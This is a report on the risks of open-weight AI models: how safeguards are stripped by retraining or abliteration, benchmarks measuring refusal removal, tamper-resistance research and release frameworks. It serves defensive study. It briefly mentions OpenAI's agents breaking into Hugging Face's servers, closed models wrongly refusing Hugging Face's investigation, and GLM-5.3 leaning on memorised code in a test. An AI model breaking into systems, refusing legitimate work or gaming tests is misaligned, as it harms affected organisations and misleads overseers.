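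These pressures are weaker for a developer that publishes weights. It may earn nothing from downloads, in which case it has no subscription income to fund safeguards or to lose when users leave. It cannot monitor or filter other people's copies, so it has to do most of its safety work before release. Misuse of those copies may also never hurt its reputation.

Many publishers still have a business or reputation to protect. Some sell hosted access to the same models, and others hope to attract staff, investors or cloud customers. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, and a scandal over gpt-oss would have hurt that business.

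Publishing model weights may also affect how careful closed developers are. A strong free model shortens the leader's lead, which reduces the leader's safety precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. But it also limits what the winner can charge, and a smaller prize gives firms less reason to race. The race models cannot show which effect is larger, because none of them includes one team copying another's technology.

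There is little evidence on how companies that publish model weights behave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 scores for companies' plans to manage extreme risks. The highest score, Anthropic's, was 1.0, a D. Meta, which published its leading models' weights at the time, scored 0.33, and the Chinese open-weight developers Zhipu and DeepSeek scored 0. But xAI, whose leading model was closed, scored 0.23, less than Meta, so weak planning was not limited to companies that published their weights.

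## Which safeguards survive when weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of most of its plan for extreme risks, however thorough that plan is. Five of the six safeguards on a hosted service then depend on whoever runs the model. The sixth is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can change.

### The layers around the model

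A company that offers a model to the public, whether its own or one it downloaded, can ask customers who they are and reserve risky abilities for people it has vetted. These checks don't reach someone who runs the model on a laptop, because that person doesn't need an account with any provider.

If a developer publishes its filters alongside the weights, a responsible host can use them, but a private user can leave them off. When people run a model themselves, no separate host can monitor their use or ban them. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that this would make a model with its safeguards removed, run on private hardware, attractive to terrorists, who have tended to favour cheap, simple and adaptable technology.

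Publishing a model's weights removes more protection if the safeguards the provider ran around it were strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a trick that works on almost any request) for less than an estimated $14,000. Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to get past the host's filters, so they avoid whatever part of that cost is due to the filters.

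A host may also want the model unguarded. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described National Socialist took an open-weight model, removed its safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88. He could have filtered and monitored customers' requests like any other provider, but he was selling the lack of restrictions.

### How well refusals resist tampering

A model usually acquires most of its abilities before developers train it to refuse harmful requests. A person with the weights can retrain the model to comply, or edit the weights directly to suppress its refusals, a method called abliteration. Either approach often leaves most of the model's abilities intact.

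*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals hold up when someone tries to remove them. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and several other institutions modified 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Other researchers had trained five of them, all versions of one Llama model, to resist tampering.

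The team used nine kinds of modification. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material, which imitates an accident, and six were malicious retraining. The last left the weights unchanged and interfered with the model's internal signals while it was answering.

After each modification, an automated grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers also gave the model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to see how much ability it had kept. They tried 40 variations of each modification on each model and reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

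That limit on lost ability makes the results more realistic, because a model that agrees to everything but gets most of it wrong is of little use to a criminal. Without the limit, the most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, answered 18% of the test questions correctly, down from 59%.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in the worst case, although their starting scores differed widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering. The Llama models had gone through substantial safety training, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct still reached 0.88. A developer's extra work on refusals therefore seems to make little difference once someone tries to remove them. An attacker would not need to find the best method either, since the six kinds of malicious retraining had average scores between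 0.76 and 0.84.

Larger models did no better in a smaller follow-up. Under one kind of malicious retraining, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative. There is less evidence about the very largest models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a demonstration of targeted removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, but describes the process as uncertain at that scale and often damaging to performance. When the article appeared in summer 2026, there was no public evidence on whether the newer Kimi K3 would resist removal. At 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 is too large for anyone to run at home, but someone with enough hardware could still offer a stripped copy as an online service.

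TAR, the best of the five defences in the main test, trains a model against simulated tampering. It lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model got only about 18% on the knowledge test, while the undefended version got about 45%. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a large loss of ability for so little protection.

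Hossain and colleagues examined only refusals, so their results don't cover models whose developers kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or defences still in development. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain concludes that current defences do not "yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model will stay safe if someone tries to modify it.

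### The same models before and after

Tech Against Terrorism's October 2026 benchmark covers many more models, including closed ones. According to LBC, the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134. Each model received 627 prompts, apparently 209 requests worded in three ways. According to Enter.co, the user openly declares a terrorist purpose in one version, makes the request as part of a clandestine operation in another, and claims to be a safety researcher in the third.

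The score, out of 100, reflects how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. A single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject is a failure, even if the model scores in the high nineties. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models failed and another 51 gave some useful advice. Both models that passed were Anthropic's.

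The similarity that CBS News reports between unmodified open-weight models and closed ones also appeared in an earlier pilot. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) lists Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, alongside Claude as the safest of 27 models. Publishing the weights does not by itself weaken a model's refusals, and developers of open-weight models can train refusals as well as anyone else. But the benchmark grades answers one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a hosted model's provider would notice a hundred suspicious questions from one account and close the account.

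All 13 stripped models in the test failed, including the copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored about 3 compared with the original's 97. The unmodified Falcon3-7B scored 99. When a tester who claimed to be a terrorist asked it for help with a fake charity, it suggested volunteering for a real one. CBS News reports that a stripped version answered with 12 tactics. As in TamperBench, strong refusals before modification did not predict which safeguards remained afterwards.

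Running a model privately can weaken its safeguards even when nobody modifies it. Testers who said they were terrorists got usable answers to just under 2% of their requests, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers. A hosted provider can ask for proof that a user is a researcher, but nobody checks that claim when the model runs on the user's own laptop. Refusals that depend on the user's stated purpose therefore work better when a provider verifies accounts.

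Neither test shows whether anyone could carry out an attack with the answers. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges this about its benchmark, according to CBS News. TamperBench's grader gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, but a convincing answer about chemistry may be wrong. Both tests provide good evidence that modification removes refusals. The danger a modified model poses depends on the knowledge the original model contained.

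### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals accidentally when they fine-tune it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn about this in their joint guidance, and TamperBench provides some experimental support. After the benchmark's two harmless kinds of fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after the malicious kinds. The model lost little ability, so a company that fine-tuned it for customer service and checked only whether it still worked would probably notice nothing wrong.

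The 0.35 figure probably overstates the damage in a typical accident, because Hossain and colleagues again searched for the most harmful of the 40 variations. A company fine-tuning a model for its own purposes would not do that. The experiment shows that harmless training can do this much damage, but not how often it does in practice.

Accidental loss of safeguards is easier to deal with than deliberate removal, because the people fine-tuning the model would want to know about it. They can repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning and add filters if the model does badly. The tests need not be expensive. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told CBS News that his organisation could run its benchmark for $500. A small firm may still skip the tests because it doesn't know about the problem or because the harm would fall on someone else.

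Closed models can also lose their safety behaviour through fine-tuning. *Guardrails Under Test* mentions a commercial model that lost it through its provider's own paid fine-tuning service. But the altered model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can filter its answers or shut it down.

### Counting the modified copies

Estimates of how many modified models are available range from a few thousand to tens of thousands, largely because researchers count different things. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports a count that NPR published in May 2026, which covers only abliterated models on Hugging Face. *Free software easily strips guardrails from Meta, Google's open AI models* reports a narrower count from an investigation by the Financial Times and the security company Alice. It includes only models made with one program, and the program's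 author supplied the figure.

Two academic studies from 2025 searched more broadly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traced links between models and training datasets on Hugging Face to find uncensored models of any kind. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, by Bahrad Sokhansanj, examined repositories of models that people had altered to get round their safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism's count is the broadest and covers anything advertised as uncensored or lacking safeguards.

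| Source of the count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times and Alice | Models made with one program | Over 3,500 |
| NPR, 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| NPR, May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Sokhansanj, 2025 | Repositories of safety-modified models | 8,608 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025 | Uncensored models of any kind | 11,598 |
| Tech Against Terrorism, September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

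The 29,000 repositories contain fewer than 29,000 distinct models. A repository is a folder of files, and one modified model can appear in several because people upload compressed versions for different machines. Sokhansanj found that more than half of the modified models came in a format suited to consumer hardware. Advertising a model as having no safeguards does not prove that they are gone. The wider definitions also include models that never had safeguards. The most popular entry in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

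The tenfold rise NPR reported is the clearest sign of growth, since it follows one kind of model over time. But it probably exaggerates the growth of modified models as a whole. Abliteration was new in 2024 and has since overtaken the older methods, so some of the rise will be people switching to it.

Download counts measure use only roughly. The program's author told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times since the previous year. He has an interest in reporting a large number, and one person or automated system can download a model many times, while a single download can serve any number of users. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so most of the copies in any count attract little interest.

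These numbers don't measure what people do with the models. WXXI News mentions legitimate uses, namely security research and police simulations of attacks, but also accounts on X whose owners said they had made pornography and a forum user seeking help with scam calls. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". He said that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models mistook Hugging Face's investigation for an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models.

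### Flaws that turn up later

When users find a new way round a hosted model's refusals, the provider can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it, and the change reaches every customer at once. *Guardrails Under Test* cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of a model the company can withdraw if a government considers it a security risk. Once weights are published, anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old version.

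Developers also have little time to act before others upload modified copies. Enter.co reports that versions of new open-weight models without their safeguards took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024, and now take less than three. Tech Against Terrorism found versions of one Alibaba model advertised as having no safeguards within a day of the model's release. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability a week after publication, deleting its own listing won't remove the modified versions others have already uploaded.

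The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the hacking ability of open-weight models, said publishing weights creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute also counted this permanence as a benefit, because users can build on a model that no provider can change or shut down. A hospital that has spent months checking one version can keep using it even if the developer replaces it or goes out of business.

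## Attempts to build safeguards that cannot be removed

Because nobody can recall published weights, researchers have tried to build safeguards into them that survive later modification. No method fully achieves this, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) do not expect one to, writing in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make removal so laborious that most attackers give up, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless the testers report how hard they tried to break the safeguard.

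### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to what the model learned in training, so the attacker gains much less if the model never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with much of the biology relevant to weapons removed.

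The filter used a list of suspicious terms that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Software searched the training text for these terms and passed nearly 92% of it without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything else. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and the researchers restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

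The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virus engineering, which are related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess. They also made a harder version that hid the alternative answers, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects showed no overall decline.

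O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models still did poorly on the biology questions, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, so filtering also protects against accidental loss of safeguards.

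The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so computing power would not stop many people from going further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The public dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapons material would require rarer expertise. These requirements may well stop an amateur, but a government laboratory already has the experts.

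An attacker can also get around filtering by putting the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given each question with its abstract. A model with a search tool could look up such facts itself. The researchers argue that a person could run the same search, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is good when the fact is in one readable abstract, but weaker when a novice needs help combining twenty technical papers.

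A second defence, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up. This made the models much worse at using facts in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

These were small, text-only models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, and even the unfiltered ones had only moderate biology knowledge. A larger model might infer the missing facts from harmless related material, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

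OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full biology datasets. After the team trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. One likely reason is that many facts in a large collection are repeated, so half of it still contains most of them. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They add that comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much they removed.

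### Why hacking is harder to filter

Dangerous biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove those documents from the training data and still have a model that writes good emails and explains photosynthesis. Hacking is harder to remove because it takes much the same skills as ordinary programming. Someone breaking into a program reads its code, notices where it handles an unusual input badly and tests the idea, much as a programmer fixing the same bug would. A model trained without attack manuals would keep most of the skill, and removing enough code to eliminate the skill would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

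When Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss on hacking exercises, most of its remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Anyone who fixes those problems to build a better office assistant will probably also make the model better at hacking. The Chinese developer Z.AI titled its August 2026 announcement of the GLM-5.3 model "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities".

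Filtering also seems to work badly on tendencies, as opposed to knowledge. Two other teams filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing documents does little to stop a model from being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests because neither requires many precise facts.

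### Training a model to resist change

Other researchers accept that a model will learn dangerous material and try to make it harder for later training to bring that material out. In tamper-resistant training, the approach behind TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model's weights and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. In tests reported in 2024, TAR's safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

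Later tests were less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and unreliable, and because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. TamperBench later found a similar loss of ability. Circuit breaking, which had done best in earlier comparisons, quickly stopped working when models were fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text.

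Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, can also be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Unrelated examples cannot teach a model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. An earlier study quoted in *Deep Ignorance* describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain, which would explain why so little further training exposes them.

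Defences can also look stronger than they are because their inventors choose the attacks used to test them. A method may withstand one type of fine-tuning but fail when someone changes the settings, and a test with only a few attacks won't reveal this. The results for data filtering have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues ran more fine-tuning than earlier studies of comparable models, but they acknowledge that other attacks would probably extract more from their models.

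### Modules that a developer can delete

With filtering, a developer must decide before training what a model should never know. A hospital might have a good reason to want a model that knows virology, and serving both the hospital and the public would require two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make several versions of a model from one training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, an American technology company, and two members work at Anthropic.

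The GRAM method adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module before publishing the weights and keep a complete copy for approved customers. If the developer published all the modules, a downloader could switch them on.

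In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module was about as effective at removing a subject as training a separate model without it. Producing five versions of the model this way took a fifth of the training needed for five separate filtered models. In tests of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more when a subject was removed. The team trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once, so chance could have affected those results.

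GRAM did best when the training data was poorly labelled, as web text usually is. The researchers removed the labels from half the data and measured how well each model predicted text on the restricted subjects. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while GRAM did as well as one that had completed 60%. Much of GRAM's remaining ability was probably general knowledge of language. Ordinary filtering lets unlabelled virology text into the whole model, whereas GRAM's virology module seems to absorb much of it.

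There is less evidence that GRAM would stop a determined attacker. The team tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The team also measured only how well the models predicted text. The cybersecurity material was research papers, so a model that predicts them badly may still be able to find flaws in code. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, or whether the method would work in models as large as the leading ones.

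### Testing the worst version before release

Developers can test what tampering would produce even if they can't prevent it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

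They began by rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version in biology, using a web browser and exercises that included finding errors planted in laboratory instructions. They trained another version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

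The team compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had also freed from refusals, and with several open-weight models.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
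| Long answers about stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. No version of it beat o3, and neither model could get through any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

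OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already placed o3 below that level. According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, because the model seemed to add only a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology.

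OpenAI's hostile training of gpt-oss was a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. The comparison with open-weight rivals may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, since the team did not give those models the same training. But the study could also have missed some of what an attacker might achieve, because the researchers did not return the filtered-out biology documents to the training data and used fairly simple software around the model. SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI's own advisers judged the overall result, and the company had a product to launch.

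Comparing new models with existing ones also has a problem that better testing would not fix. If each model can be a little more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases could end with one that nobody would have approved at the start. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering a model's total danger as well as the danger it adds.

The study also described its imagined attacker, which many studies do not do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes specifying six things about the attacker before testing begins: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A result that is reassuring about a lone amateur with a weekend may not apply to a funded group with two years. Even when the attacker is specified, a test that finds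 no danger does not prove that none exists.

### Filters for people who want them

Developers can also publish a guard model, a separate program that checks prompts and answers for dangerous content. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Mistral's Shieldstral are examples. A school or small business that runs an open-weight model can install one instead of building its own filter, and this should prevent some accidents and casual misuse.

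A guard model is optional, like any filter outside the weights, so it doesn't make misuse harder for someone who chose a downloaded model to avoid restrictions.

### Unsolved problems and who would pay

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems, covering training data, tamper-resistant training, testing, gradual release, and tracing models after publication. One basic problem is how to filter training text in hundreds of languages without discarding too much useful scientific text. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only after a long training run, and then have to start again.

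Companies have limited commercial reasons to do this work, since customers care mostly about harm to themselves and a developer that publishes a better method also helps its rivals. Roland and colleagues admit that leading companies may not want the added complexity of modular training. Filtering took little computing power in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but it may weaken a model in subjects that paying customers care about. Several large developers say they filter dangerous material, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it had removed, how much, and how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough the filtering was.

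### Thresholds for publishing weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, attempts to turn this evidence into rules for deciding when to publish models. Tse and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu. Z.AI had scored 0 for its planning in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 assessment. The framework is voluntary and applies to open-weight models near the limit of current ability.

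The main proposal from Tse and colleagues is that an open-weight model should face restrictions at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can rely partly on monitoring and bans, while the developer of an open-weight model has to consider the most a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do. They therefore call hostile fine-tuning a necessary part of testing before release. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, anyone can use it, including amateurs.

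The framework weighs four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, might make it acceptable to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously retrained versions.
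- **Yellow:** the developer limits access, for example to vetted researchers or a hosted service, or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a "red line" for a danger such as biological or cyber attacks. A companion document from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI defines these lines.

Attackers can remove refusals so easily that a developer could hardly justify placing a model in the green zone by pointing to its good behaviour. The developer would need evidence that the model lacked dangerous knowledge or that society could cope with the misuse of that knowledge.

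But the framework does not specify how much lower the threshold for open-weight models should be, or how to weigh the four considerations against each other. Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. The least cautious developer could follow every step and still publish a model the others would withhold.

Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The partners could report problems before the weights were published, while Z.AI could still change or withhold the model.

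## What freely downloadable models can do

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Researchers often judge open-weight models by their capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model with an ability that only a few companies now control.

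### Measuring the lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag on a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months.

The rule can exaggerate small differences in score. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in January and a new one scored 60 in May. An open-weight model released in July would lag by six months if it scored 50, but by only two months if it scored 51. The lag in months also doesn't show the remaining gap in scores. When GLM-5.2 reached 51 on the index, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60.

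The lag also depends on the test. Two government bodies examined GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), focused on hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also covered general ability.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
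|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

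One reason for the spread is that some tests are too easy to separate the best models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI recorded 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for the closed Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Another reason is that public questions can end up in a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but on its private test CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

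Keeping test questions private doesn't help much if they use public code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the memorised code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation probably inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is hard to judge.

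### General ability

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of about three months, or 7 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. It puts the lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

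A one-month change is too small to show that open-weight models are falling behind, because the underlying scores are uncertain. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model of April 2026, runs from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, so the gap between two models may be more certain than either score.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on data from outside the institute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A general estimate of three or four months is therefore a poor guide to the lag on any particular ability, and the dangerous abilities matter most for safety.

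### Hacking

AISI used two kinds of test in its July study. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

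For the second kind, AISI's experts built simulated computer networks and let the models attack them without help. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens of text per attempt.

AISI puts the lag between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or had trouble keeping to a long plan.

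AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The institute also warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

### A prediction from the lag

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one of them should have completed "The Last Ones" between August and November.

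One, Kimi K3, did so slightly early. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, reports that K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts. The lag to a first success was therefore about three months.

Kimi K3 was still much less reliable than the best closed models, which completed six or seven out of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

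That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, as in the simulation. A company with a competent security team might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. The simulated network has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a deliberate path for the attacker, who starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone has directed it and given it access.

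K3 did worse at writing exploits, code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it. The two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the target. The leading closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. According to The Decoder, one possible reason for the gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers.

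### GLM-5.3

A month later, GLM-5.3 had closed most of that gap with Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests on the same browser component, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test of taking control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

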